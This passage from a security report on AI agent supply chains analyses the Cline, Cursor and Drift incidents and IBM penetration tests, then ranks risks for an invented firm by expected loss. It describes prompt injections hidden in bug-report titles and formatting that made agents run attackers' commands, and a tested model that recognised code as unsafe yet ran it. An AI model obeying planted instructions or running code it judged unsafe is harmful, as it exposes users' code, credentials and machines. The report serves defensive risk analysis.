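In the Drift case, a narrow scope would probably have helped Cloudflare most. Cloudflare used the chat agent to let website visitors contact the company, which may not have required permission to export every old support case. A limit on network addresses could also have blocked the theft, because the attacker connected from outside the known list of addresses that Drift used.

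Short-lived tokens would have helped less, because the attacker also took refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week, but the attacker was in its Salesforce system for only five days and exported the data in three minutes. Short lifetimes are more useful for keys forgotten in old tickets and files.

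Provenance marks work only if the harness keeps them when it copies or summarises an entry. When the support agent turns a customer's email into a note, the note should keep the mark "written by a stranger". Otherwise, the agent's name on the note would make the text look trustworthy. Entries should also keep their marks when the system moves them to a shared store.

The invented firm should start with the credentials on its shared platform, because one theft there would give an attacker access to both mailboxes, the customer database and possibly the payments ledger. It can limit what each credential can access and accept it only from the platform's own addresses. Next, it should move suppliers' bank details out of the wiki and into a record that only finance staff can change, and have the finance agent take account numbers only from that record. After that, it should search old tickets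 for passwords and keys, delete them, and ask the customers who sent them to replace them.

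## Which agent-building platforms need protection first?

In the invented firm, the shared platform matters because it holds the credentials of two agents. Other platforms matter because whoever controls them can change the code that agents run. A firm should first protect the platforms that would give an attacker access to the most agents, or to machines that publish software to other people.

### What each kind of platform holds

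Agent-building platforms include model gateways, frameworks such as LangChain, and coding assistants, which often run on a developer's own machine. Visual agent builders, such as Langflow, let people assemble agents on screen from ready-made parts. Extension marketplaces distribute add-ons for editors and assistants, and hosted runtimes run finished agents on a supplier's computers. One company may offer more than one of these, as Cursor does with its coding assistant and marketplace.

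| Platform | What it holds | If an attacker takes over one installation or account | If an attacker takes over the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Code that runs inside each agent, with that agent's credentials | One agent | Every firm that installs the bad release |
| Visual agent builder | Agent designs, prompts, keys to connected systems | All the agents one firm built there | Possibly every customer, if the supplier hosts it |
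| Coding assistant | Source code and anything the developer can access | One developer, plus users of any software that developer can publish | Every developer who installs the update |
| Model gateway | Prompts, replies, keys to models | Every agent behind it | Every firm that installs the bad release or uses the hosted service |
| Extension marketplace | The power to deliver updates | One publisher's extensions | Everyone who installs a tampered extension |
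| Hosted runtime | Running agents, with their credentials, memory and files | One customer | Possibly every customer |

The last two columns can differ greatly for the same product. Someone who steals the password of the invented firm's gateway administrator puts three agents at risk, while someone who slips malicious code into the gateway's next release puts at risk those agents and every other firm that installs it. The map should therefore have one entry for the installed copy and another for the channel that delivers its updates.

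### Cline: from a bug report to a published release

Cline is an open-source coding agent, and one version of it runs from the command line. On 17 February 2026, someone without authorisation published version 2.3.0 of this command-line tool on npm. As Rizwan explains in *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline's own report, the weakness began with an agent that sorted bug reports. The path had four steps:

1. Any GitHub user could open a bug report, and from 21 December 2025 an agent running on Claude read each new one. The agent could run shell commands.
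2. Instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's commands on the temporary machine where it worked. That machine had no permission to change Cline's code.
3. The sorting job shared a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant files there.
4. The nightly job would load the planted files, and it had access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

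Ranking the sorting agent by its own permissions would have put it near the bottom of the list. The danger was its connection to the cache, which GitHub makes available to every automated job in a repository, even jobs that don't use it. According to The Hacker News, the nightly job's tokens were also more powerful than they looked, giving the same access as the tokens for full releases.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But someone deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page staff used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Eight days later, the intruder used the exposed token to publish the release. Rizwan does not say when the token was stolen.

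The release was available for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, estimates that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, which may include repeat downloads by the same user or automated system. The intruder left the main program unchanged from the previous version and added only a command that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework.

Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the command did not start its background service. But the intruder could have used the same command to install a credential stealer on all of those machines. Cline checked every release since 21 December on its four distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version.

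### TeamPCP: a scanner and a gateway

The TeamPCP group attacked Trivy, which scans software for security flaws, and LiteLLM, a model gateway, according to findings by the security firm Wiz, summarised by the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Many developers trust both tools. In each case, attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud environments. The group also stole keys to AI models.

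Attackers have a short path from a trusted tool to the credentials it can reach, and from there to the cloud. Scanners and gateways both need a lot of access to do their work. A scanner often runs on the machines that build software, and a gateway usually holds the keys to several model providers. Thoughtworks gives no dates or victim numbers for the campaign, so its account is better evidence of how fast such attackers move than of how many firms they reached.

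Since these attackers need only hours, the map should show who can revoke each credential the gateway can reach, so that staff can revoke them all on the day they hear of a breach.

If a scanner runs on the machine that builds the finance agent, someone who controls the scanner may be able to change the agent before it starts. The scanner therefore counts as a dependency, though it is easy to leave off a map of agents because no agent calls it. Any other program on the build machine also counts as a dependency.

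### Cursor: from a supplier's key to developers' machines

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace delivered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor explained the cause in November. The table is based on two reports of that explanation, Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026) and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

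| What the attacker held | What it opened |
|---|---|
| A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others | Read-only storage with records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025 |
| Credentials left in those records | Internal services with archived code, some support data, and credentials that users had sent to support |
| A stolen internal credential | The cache that supplied Cursor's marketplace |
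| A tampered copy of the extension in that cache | The machines of at most 5,000 users |

The first key was read-only and the storage held no production code, so a permission review would probably have rated this connection low risk. The danger came from what people and agents had left in the records. Although TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the exposed records came from fewer than 0.05% of users and the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers, the exposed data was enough to get the attacker inside.

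According to TecnoAndroid, Cursor detected the intrusion before the attack on the marketplace. Cursor revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attacker already had another credential that could publish extensions. If that order of events is right, Cursor, like Cline, cleaned up after an exposure but left one publishing credential working. A map linking every credential to the locations of its copies would make such a gap easier to find. Cursor was still detecting malicious activity on 1 November, three days after removing the extension.

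The extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension tried to give the attacker remote login access that would survive a restart. The login would have failed on most Windows and Mac machines because the malicious code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still sent out details of the machine. These included the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like keys or passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). An attacker could use that list to decide which machines to return to. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the attacker's access.

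At most 5,000 people received the malicious copy, and Cursor's findings suggest that the attacker could enter far fewer machines.

Nobody could have spotted the malicious extension by its name or publisher, since both were Anthropic's. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313. Cursor later added 2.1.312, so firms that had checked only for 2.1.313 had to check again. The source was also unclear at first. Researchers at the security firm Phorion said they had found the malicious copy on Open VSX, the public marketplace that Cursor draws on. Another researcher disputed this, and Cursor later said that Open VSX was unaffected.

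Developers who got Claude Code from Microsoft's marketplace or from npm were not at risk. Two machines could therefore list the same extension and version number even though only one had the malicious copy, so the map should record each extension's source and hash.

### Break-in tests on two agent products

Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) describe two such tests they carried out in 2025. Both products were proprietary and had gone through formal reviews, which might have been expected to catch the simpler weaknesses.

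The first product was an assistant that fixes reported bugs. When a developer reads a report on GitHub and tags it, the assistant looks for the faulty code and suggests a change. The testers found that anyone who could file a report could hide instructions in its formatting, which the assistant would read but the developer would see as blank space.

The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands can start other programs, and the testers used them to run whatever they liked on the supplier's machine. From there they reached cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant, so a bug report in one project could have exposed the code of many others.

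The second product let customers build chat agents from ready-made tools or their own Python tools. It is the closest of these cases to a visual agent builder. Customers' code could run system commands on the supplier's machine and contact any outside address. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a test screen that bypassed the model, so even a model that refused unsafe code would not have stopped them.

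The machine also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some files remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's. A hosted builder could therefore be more dangerous than its users expect, because someone who builds a harmless agent with no access to customer records may still upload a test file that contains them.

Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protection they had relied on. They describe three defences that failed:

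- **Human approval.** The first team said that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the person could not see the hidden instructions.
- **Lists of allowed and forbidden commands.** These checked the text of a command and missed some of what it could do.
- **Existing cloud monitoring.** It looked for suspicious outsiders, and the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

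The testers could read the first product's code and worked on a copy separate from live services. They argue that a determined attacker could have worked out the same things from outside. The assistant posted detailed replies even when an attack failed, which would have helped an attacker, who could also have practised on a private project first. Tests of only two products cannot show how common these weaknesses are, but they do show that formal review did not remove them.

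The same researchers examined OpenClaw's design in February 2026. Its developers had added many protections, including isolated containers for some tools. However, the main session ran outside a container by default, usually with all the permissions of the person who installed OpenClaw, so a prompt injection could in theory make the agent switch off its own protections. The permission rules also apply at several levels and can override one another, which makes it easy for users to allow more than they intended. A firm that runs such a framework on its own machines is responsible for isolating it, because no supplier does so.

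### What research on platform defences covers

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why there is so little better evidence. It reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents that use outside tools, found in searches that ended in March 2026. Ten had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, three came from laboratories, and 37 were preprints.

The set included 11 papers on attacks, 12 on defences and 10 on benchmarks, but only three audits and two papers on operations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the field is fairly good at describing attacks but weak on controlling agents after release, including revoking their permissions. Most benchmarks measure whether an attack succeeds, but they rarely measure whether an agent had more access than it needed or how well its owner could recover.

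Those neglected subjects are the ones that mattered at Cline and Cursor. A prompt injection benchmark might have shown that Cline's sorting agent was easy to fool, but not that it shared a cache with the release job or that staff would later delete the wrong token. A firm choosing a platform learns only a little from published attack success rates, and should also ask the supplier how it revokes credentials and checks that they no longer work.

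Switching to another well-known coding assistant may not help much either. Chen and colleagues cite audits between April and September 2025 that found exploitable weaknesses in eight such assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cline. Suppliers may have since fixed many of these weaknesses.

### What customers and suppliers can each change

| Protection | What a customer can do | What only the supplier can do |
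|---|---|---|
| Updates | Wait before installing, and check the file's hash | Control who can publish, and withdraw bad releases quickly |
| Permissions | Run tools without administrator rights and block unneeded network access | Offer permissions narrow enough to be useful |
| Secrets | Keep keys off developers' machines and out of prompts | Remove keys from stored sessions and support records |
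| Build machines | Publish from a machine that runs no assistants | Do the same for the platform's own releases |
| Isolation | Keep sensitive agents in a separate account | Separate customers' files, networks and running code |

Waiting one day before installing updates would have kept out both Cline's bad release and the tampered extension, as long as the firm applied the wait to the file it actually received. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the Cline release about 14 minutes after it appeared, but the release stayed available for nearly eight hours. Waiting works because someone else usually finds the problem first, so it would stop working if everyone waited and nobody checked new releases.

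A firm should count the day from when it first sees a file with a particular hash, and restart the count if the hash changes. At Cursor, the attacker replaced stored copies of particular versions, so a rule that counted from a version's release date could have accepted a tampered copy of an older version.

Withholding administrator rights did more than any other customer-side measure to limit the damage from the extension, and it cost nothing on machines that already lacked them. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would also have stopped the extension from reporting back. But developers often need to reach new sites, so a firm may have to limit this rule to the separate environment where the assistant runs.

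A firm can store keys in a secrets manager, a service that provides a key when a program needs it, instead of in the settings that the malicious extension listed. This leaves less to steal, but malicious code running as the developer can still request a key while the developer is logged in.

Customers can also send less data. Cursor says the stolen session records did not include users who had turned on Privacy Mode. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, advises firms to practise cutting off a supplier and to restrict every key they give a supplier to certain network addresses. That restriction might have made Cursor's key useless outside Fireworks.

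**Build machines.** Publishing credentials should be on a machine that runs no coding assistant and reads no text from strangers. Cline's jobs already ran on temporary machines, but they shared a cache, which undid much of the benefit. So a firm that separates two machines also has to separate their caches, storage and credentials. Cline has since stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials.

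Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token. Each release now gets temporary permission to publish and a signed record of the source code it came from. Plate advises customers to watch for these records and to be suspicious if they suddenly disappear. He also wants package owners to disable publishing with ordinary tokens, since a thief could otherwise use a stolen one to bypass the new system.

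Such controls would not have been enough at Cursor, because the attacker changed the copy of the extension that the marketplace distributed and never compromised Anthropic's release process. To catch this, the editor would have to check each extension against its publisher's signature before installing it, and only the companies that run the editor and the marketplace can make that check routine.

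Marketplaces also depend on publishers to protect their tokens. Barbero (2025) reports in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* that Wiz had found publishing tokens that developers accidentally left in public code, including some for Open VSX accounts.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend that suppliers treat everything an agent runs as untrusted and isolate it. A customer cannot add isolation to someone else's service but can test for it with the supplier's consent. The customer opens two accounts, leaves a harmless marked file in one, and looks for it from the other account and in a later session. Finding the file would be a good reason to keep payments off that platform, but not finding it would be much weaker evidence that the isolation works.

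The hypothetical firm should begin with its shared platform. If a supplier hosts the platform, the firm could move the finance agent to a separate account, so that an attacker who takes over the support agent's account cannot also make payments.

The gateway should come next. Someone who controls it could alter the model's replies to all three agents, but the payment check from the earlier section would still stop a transfer to a new bank account. The coding assistant can come third if the firm writes software only for itself. If the firm publishes software to customers, the machine that builds and releases it should move ahead of the gateway, because a single bad release would put those customers in the same position as Cline's customers.

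## How can unlike components be ranked against one another?

The invented firm now has separate shortlists for tools, for data stores and credentials, and for platforms, and it can't easily merge them. An attacker might take over the gateway through a bad release but poison ticket search by writing a ticket, and the two compromises would put different things at risk. To compare them, the firm needs a common unit, usually expected annual loss, which is the yearly probability of a compromise multiplied by the loss it would cause. A good map provides most of the information needed to estimate the loss, but the probability is much harder to estimate.

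### Working backwards from the outcome

A criticality analysis begins with an organisation's goals and works back to the components that could make it miss them. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a version called Crown Jewels Analysis. MITRE (2021) defines a crown jewel as hardware, software or data whose failure would make an organisation fail at a major objective. Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, explain the steps for sites such as power plants, but the same steps work for the invented firm:

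| Step | What the analysts list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objectives | Pay suppliers correctly |
| 2 | Tasks that support each objective | Check invoices and schedule payments |
| 3 | System functions that each task needs | Read the inbox, get the model's reply, record the payment |
| 4 | Assets that provide each function | Email server, gateway, payments ledger |

People who know the organisation then rate each link by how badly losing the lower item would hurt the upper one. The scale has four levels: total failure, significant degradation, partial loss with a workaround, and little or no loss. Readers can follow the finished chart down from an objective to see what it depends on, or up from an asset to see what its failure would affect. Software can simulate failures by switching off one or more assets and following the effects upwards.

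Often no one person in an organisation could draw the whole chart, so Kertzner and colleagues recommend consulting owners, managers, operators and technicians. At the invented firm, the finance team knows which payments can't wait, and an engineer knows that the finance agent can't work without the gateway.

For agents, the experts should rate each link twice, once for an outage and once for tampering. Staff can work around a gateway outage by paying invoices by hand, but tampering with the gateway could make the firm fail at the objective. MITRE's definition covers both because it includes failure to operate as intended, but someone who hears "failure" will probably picture an outage.

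Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018), in *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, add a check in the opposite direction. Their guide, NIST IR 8179, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and adapts a method from safety engineering. It has five processes:

- **A.** The organisation agrees on a procedure.
- **B.** A programme manager identifies the workflows that matter most to its goals.
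- **C.** System designers find the systems those workflows need, and give each a provisional level of criticality.
- **D.** Engineers do the same for the components of those systems.
- **E.** The programme manager or a joint group traces effects back up from components to systems to workflows, takes existing controls into account, and sets the final levels.

Process E matters a great deal for agents, because an analyst who works only from the top down never examines components outside the important workflows. Such an analyst would probably have dropped Cline's bug-sorting agent early, but one working up from the shared cache would have reached the job that published releases.

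### What an attacker could do to each part

Both methods predate today's agents, and they give analysts no standard way to distinguish an attacker who can rewrite a whole prompt from one who can only add a sentence to it. Three researchers at Intel proposed a vocabulary for this in May 2025. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, sort the assets of an AI system into eight types. The examples here come from the invented firm:

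| Asset type | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A customer's email, a tool's description, the tickets that a search returns |
| Outputs | A draft reply, or a request to make a payment |
| Output details or explanations | The model's stated reasons for a payment |
| Datasets | The model's training data, and the wiki's document index |
| Model parameters | The numbers inside the model that determine its replies |
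| Validation or monitoring criteria | The threshold at which a payment looks suspicious |
| Validation or monitoring results | A report of the agent's past errors |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design and training |

They then list nine capabilities that an attacker might gain over an asset. Four concern reading: seeing all of it, seeing part of it, inferring its contents, and observing when something uses it. Four concern writing: changing anything, changing it within limits, influencing it indirectly, and contributing to it without being able to read it. The ninth is withholding the asset from the people or programs that need it.

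Defenders start with the parts they can examine. For each vulnerability, they record which asset it affects and what capability it would give an attacker. For parts from outside, such as a supplier's model, they record what an attacker could already have done to the part and why they believe that. Next they break each known attack into the minimum capabilities it needs and compare these with the capabilities they recorded. An attack is in scope if an attacker could get every capability it needs. Defenders can reuse the same record whenever someone publishes a new attack.

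Capabilities usually weaken as they pass along dependencies. A customer can write anything in her own ticket, but when ticket search adds the ticket to a prompt, she contributes only part of the prompt, and the prompt only influences the model's output. An analyst who assumed she had full control at every step would exaggerate the danger.

Some attacks also require the attacker to do several things. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, in which an attacker trains a content filter to pass any image that contains a hidden pattern. The attack works only if the attacker both gets the pattern into the training data and later submits an image that contains it.

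One of the two worked cases is a coding agent that writes and builds Rust programs. An attacker's prompt tells the agent to use one of the company's internal packages, and the agent adds the name without specifying the company's private registry. The build tool then downloads the attacker's package of the same name from the public registry, which is known as dependency confusion. The attack requires the name of an internal package and the agent's permissions to edit project files and run builds, both of which are ordinary for its job.

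The scheme's eight types also describe the AI itself better than the ordinary software around it. The case's asset list includes credentials, the project's code and the environment where commands run, and none of these fits the types well. The two cases illustrate the method but do not test whether it finds more threats than other methods. The method's rule for outside parts also needs care, because the researchers accept a producer's reputation as a reason for trust, and the stolen-credential code in Microsoft's agent framework came from a producer with a good reputation.

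The method gives defenders a list of possible attacks, and the two older methods give them levels of criticality. A firm can't multiply a level such as "significant degradation" by 4%, so it has to express the harm in money to rank the components.

### Reach on a directed graph

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here each point is a component, and an arrow from A to B means that someone who controls A might be able to affect B. A component's reach is everything an analyst can get to from it by following arrows. To find it, the analyst marks every component one arrow away, then every component one arrow away from those, and continues until no new ones appear.

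The arrows show how harm flows, which is sometimes in the opposite direction to the dependency. The support agent depends on ticket search, but harm flows from ticket search to the agent. The agent also depends on the customer database, and harm can flow both ways between them because the agent can take records and a false record can mislead the agent. An analyst who reuses a dependency map without checking each arrow's direction will get the reach of some components wrong.

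Which arrows to follow also depends on the kind of compromise. agent-bom ranks findings by reach. It counts credentials as exposed if a flaw lets an attacker run code, but not if the flaw only crashes a program.

A path shows that harm is possible, but an attack along it may still fail. The model may not follow the planted instruction, the credential may lack the permission, or a person may reject the payment. agent-bom's documentation warns that "a graph path does not prove execution or exploitation". Plain reach also treats one complete path as enough, although some attacks need two or more conditions at once.

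The firm can estimate how likely a compromise is to end in a loss. Suppose an attacker who controls the email server has a 60% chance of getting an agent to follow an instruction, and the firm's limits on the agent then fail half the time. The chance of a loss is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The 0.5 has to be the chance that the limits fail once the agent has obeyed, because the same weakness might help the attacker at both steps.

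### The example in figures

The firm values three things. Losing its source code would cost $3 million, losing customer records $4 million, and losing control of the payments ledger $6 million. These figures and those that follow are illustrative.

| Component compromised | What is in reach | Total at stake | Chance of losing it | Expected loss if compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | Customer records, ledger | $10m | 1.0 | $10m |
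| Gateway | All three | $13m | 0.5 | $6.5m |
| Payments ledger | Ledger | $6m | 1.0 | $6m |
| Customer database | Customer records | $4m | 1.0 | $4m |
| Code-repository server | Source code | $3m | 1.0 | $3m |
| Email server | Customer records, ledger | $10m | 0.3 | $3m |
| Ticket search | Customer records | $4m | 0.2 | $0.8m |

The platform scores 1.0 because it holds the agents' credentials, so an attacker who got into it would not have to trick a model. An attacker who got into the gateway would have to act through the agents, and the firm's checks, such as approval for new bank accounts, would stop some attempts.

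Multiplying by each component's yearly probability of compromise changes the order:

| Component | Yearly probability | Expected annual loss | Place by loss if compromised | Place by expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 0.04 | $260,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared platform | 0.02 | $200,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Ticket search | 0.20 | $160,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Code-repository server | 0.05 | $150,000 | 5= | 4 |
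| Email server | 0.04 | $120,000 | 5= | 5 |
| Payments ledger | 0.01 | $60,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Customer database | 0.01 | $40,000 | 4 | 7 |

Ticket search rises from last place to third. An attack through it would usually fail, but anyone can write a ticket, so the firm expects someone to plant a harmful ticket about once every five years. The ledger and the database drop in the ranking because few attackers can reach them directly.

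Each component's probability must cover only attacks that begin there. If the 0.01 for the customer database also included thefts through the platform, the firm would count those thefts twice. For the same reason, the firm counts hostile text in customers' messages under ticket search and a bad update to the email program under the email server.

The firm should keep the loss column beside the final ranking. Expected annual loss is the same for a 2% chance of losing $10 million as for a certain loss of $200,000, which is misleading if the firm could not survive the larger loss. The ranking also leaves out what protection would cost and how much it would help, both of which affect how the firm should spend its budget.

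### When a figure is wrong

These probabilities are all imprecise, so it's worth checking what happens if one is twice as high as estimated and the others stay the same.

| Probability that doubles | New expected annual loss | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | $520,000 | Still first |
| Shared platform | $400,000 | First, up from second |
| Ticket search | $320,000 | First, up from third |
| Code-repository server | $300,000 | First, up from fourth |
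| Email server | $240,000 | Second, up from fifth |
| Payments ledger | $120,000 | Equal fifth, up from sixth |
| Customer database | $80,000 | Sixth, up from seventh |

Three of the other components could take first place from the gateway. The order of ticket search and the repository server means almost nothing, because a 7% change in either figure would reverse it. But doubling any single figure would not push the gateway below second place or lift the ledger or the database above fifth.

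The firm multiplies the chance that an attack occurs by the chance that it succeeds, so doubling either has the same effect. If half of the harmful tickets, instead of a fifth, led to a loss, ticket search would cost an expected $400,000 a year and rank first.

A missing arrow can distort the ranking as much as a bad estimate. The table assumes that the support agent can email only the customer on the ticket. If it could also write to the finance agent, a hostile ticket might reach the payments ledger, and the amount at stake would rise from $4 million to $10 million. With the other figures unchanged, ticket search would again come to $400,000. The firm should therefore check the important arrows before refining the probabilities.

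### Counting incidents

The most direct way to estimate a probability is to divide the number of past incidents by the number of chances for one to occur. If 500 similar firms ran the same gateway for a year and attackers took over ten of them, the yearly probability would be about 2%. For agents, the number of chances is usually unknown. Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that the Salesloft Drift theft might have affected, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many similar services held customers' tokens that year without a theft.

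A firm learns little about its risk from its own clean record. Even if its yearly risk were 63%, it would have a 5% chance of getting through three years without a compromise. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the risk is below 2%, it would need about 150 clean years. Only firms that pooled their records could collect that much evidence.

Public lists of attacks are incomplete too. CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found that the catalogue included only 5.9% of the flaws for which sensors recorded exploitation attempts in December 2022. The paper counts failed attempts and attempts against machines that didn't have the flaw, so some of the gap may come from its looser definition of exploitation.

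### Exploit-prediction scores

For known software flaws, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses information such as the flaw's age, the software's supplier and whether exploit code is public. Anyone can download the daily scores. The main alternative, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and does not predict attacks.

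Jacobs and colleagues, who helped develop EPSS, compared it with CVSS on 192,035 published flaws. A firm that fixed the roughly 15% of flaws with the highest CVSS scores would have fixed 33.5% of those that attackers tried to exploit in the following month. Using the third version of EPSS to choose the same number would have raised that share to 90.4%. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the flaws attackers tried to exploit, but would have required fixing 58.1% of all published flaws. With EPSS, the firm could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3%.

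The researchers also found that predicted exploitation rates closely matched observed ones. EPSS had a Brier score, a measure of prediction error, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. This score makes EPSS look better than it is because exploitation is rare. Even a model that gave every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.04.

An independent test of a later version was less favourable. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and used each method to select 5% of the flaws. They then counted how many of those CISA added to its catalogue in the next 180 days.

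| Flaws published | Later added to the catalogue | Chosen by EPSS | Chosen by CVSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

CVSS gives so many flaws the same score that the tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of its 1,919 places in the 2025 test. Even the luckiest tie-breaking would have caught only nine of the 40, so tie-breaking does not explain the advantage of EPSS in that period. In early 2026, CVSS could have caught between one and five of the 11, depending on how ties were broken, and the result favours neither method. Each method missed most of the flaws in both periods.

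The two studies differ partly because they covered different sets of flaws. Jacobs and colleagues included flaws of any age, and many old flaws have a long history of attacks, which helps a model predict more. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recently published flaws that were not yet in CISA's catalogue, whose exploitation is harder to predict. They also relied on a catalogue that misses some exploitation.

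Neither study tested the current version of EPSS, version 5, released in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a ranking test, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1. The company helped build the model and sells support for it, so an outside test would be more convincing.

For the invented firm, EPSS is most useful for deciding which packages to update first and much less useful for filling in the probability column. Suppose the gateway contains three flawed packages with EPSS scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. If the flaws are independent, the chance that someone tries to exploit at least one of them within 30 days is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 8%. Over twelve such periods it would be about 62%. The firm's estimate for the gateway is 4% a year. The two figures don't conflict, because EPSS counts an attempt anywhere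 in the world, and an attacker may never try this firm or may fail to get in. As *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, EPSS also doesn't account for a firm's own protections or the harm exploitation would cause.

### Flaws without a number

EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE number, the identifier used in the main public catalogue. The first version used 16 pieces of information and was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, so a firm could score an unpublished flaw. The second version used 1,164, collected centrally by matching records from different sources by CVE number. It predicted exploitation better, but it could not score a flaw without a CVE number because there were no records to match.

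This excludes much of what can go wrong with an agent. A hostile ticket has no CVE number, and neither does a credential with too many permissions or a cache that two jobs share. The fake Postmark package worked as its developer intended, so it had no flaw to catalogue. Glow Labs found ordinary software flaws in deprecated MCP servers, but these had no CVE entries either. A firm that treated a missing score as a low score would rank all of these last.

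The sensors that supply EPSS with evidence have a similar gap. They mostly monitor internet-facing machines for network attacks, and they detect only attacks that match an existing detection rule. They would be unlikely to detect an attack on an MCP server running on a developer's laptop.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a critique of EPSS by a member of the group that oversees it. One of its conclusions is that EPSS can't replace a firm's own analysis and "should not be used by itself". That still applies, although the critique concerns the second version of EPSS.

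### Expert judgement

People have to estimate the remaining probabilities. Crown Jewels Analysis already relies on expert ratings, though Kertzner and colleagues report no test of whether two groups would rate the same organisation alike. It is probably harder to estimate the likelihood of a rare event than to judge how much the finance team needs the gateway.

The firm can at least make the estimates easier to check. It should define the event exactly, such as "someone other than our staff changes a reply that passes through the gateway within the next twelve months". Several people should each write down a range and their reasons before they discuss it, so that the most senior person doesn't set the answer. If their ranges differ widely, they may be picturing different attacks, and splitting the event into steps can show where they disagree.

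The ranking should then show the ranges. If the experts put the gateway's yearly probability between 2% and 8%, its expected annual loss lies between $130,000 and $520,000, and it could rank anywhere from first to fourth. The firm can also use the ranges to decide which estimates deserve more work. The customer database would need a yearly probability of 6.5% instead of 1% to match the gateway's original $260,000. If nobody considers that plausible, refining the database's estimate is unlikely to change the top of the list. By contrast, a week of research into how often strangers plant instructions in tickets could change the firm's first priority.

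## Which suppliers do many organisations' agents share?

The invented firm's ranking includes only the firm's own losses. Thousands of other firms may use some of the same components, and a component that ranks low for each firm can still cause an enormous total loss.

Suppose 10,000 firms have agents that use the same free package for converting dates. The package has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, and a compromise would cost each firm $50,000 (all figures are illustrative). Each firm's expected annual loss is $500, far below anything in the invented firm's table, so no firm gives the package much thought. The expected annual loss across all the firms is $5 million.

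Now suppose a paid maintainer and regular audits would halve the risk for $200,000 a year. Together the firms would save $2.5 million a year, but only $250 each. No firm of this size would spend $200,000 to save $250, and a firm that waits for someone else to pay gets the same protection for free.

The losses would also happen at the same time. If each of the 10,000 firms had a separate 1% risk, about 100 would need help in a typical year. With a shared package, most years would pass without trouble, but when the package was compromised, all 10,000 might need investigators and new credentials in the same week.

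### Measuring a supplier's position

Network measures can help to find suppliers that matter to many firms at once. Picture a chipmaker that supplies a cloud host. The host supplies two toolmakers, A and B. Three firms buy from A and two buy from B. If each arrow runs from supplier to customer, the measures come out like this:

| Measure | What it counts | Chipmaker | Host | Toolmaker A | Toolmaker B |
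|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Direct links | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Betweenness | Pairs of other organisations whose shortest path runs through this one | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Downstream reach | All organisations further along the arrows | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-step reach | The same, stopping after two arrows | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Toolmaker A has the highest degree. The host has the highest betweenness, because the chipmaker's products reach the toolmakers and firms only through the host. Customers would find it hard to work around a supplier in that position. The chipmaker has the greatest downstream reach, but the host is well ahead if the count stops after two steps.

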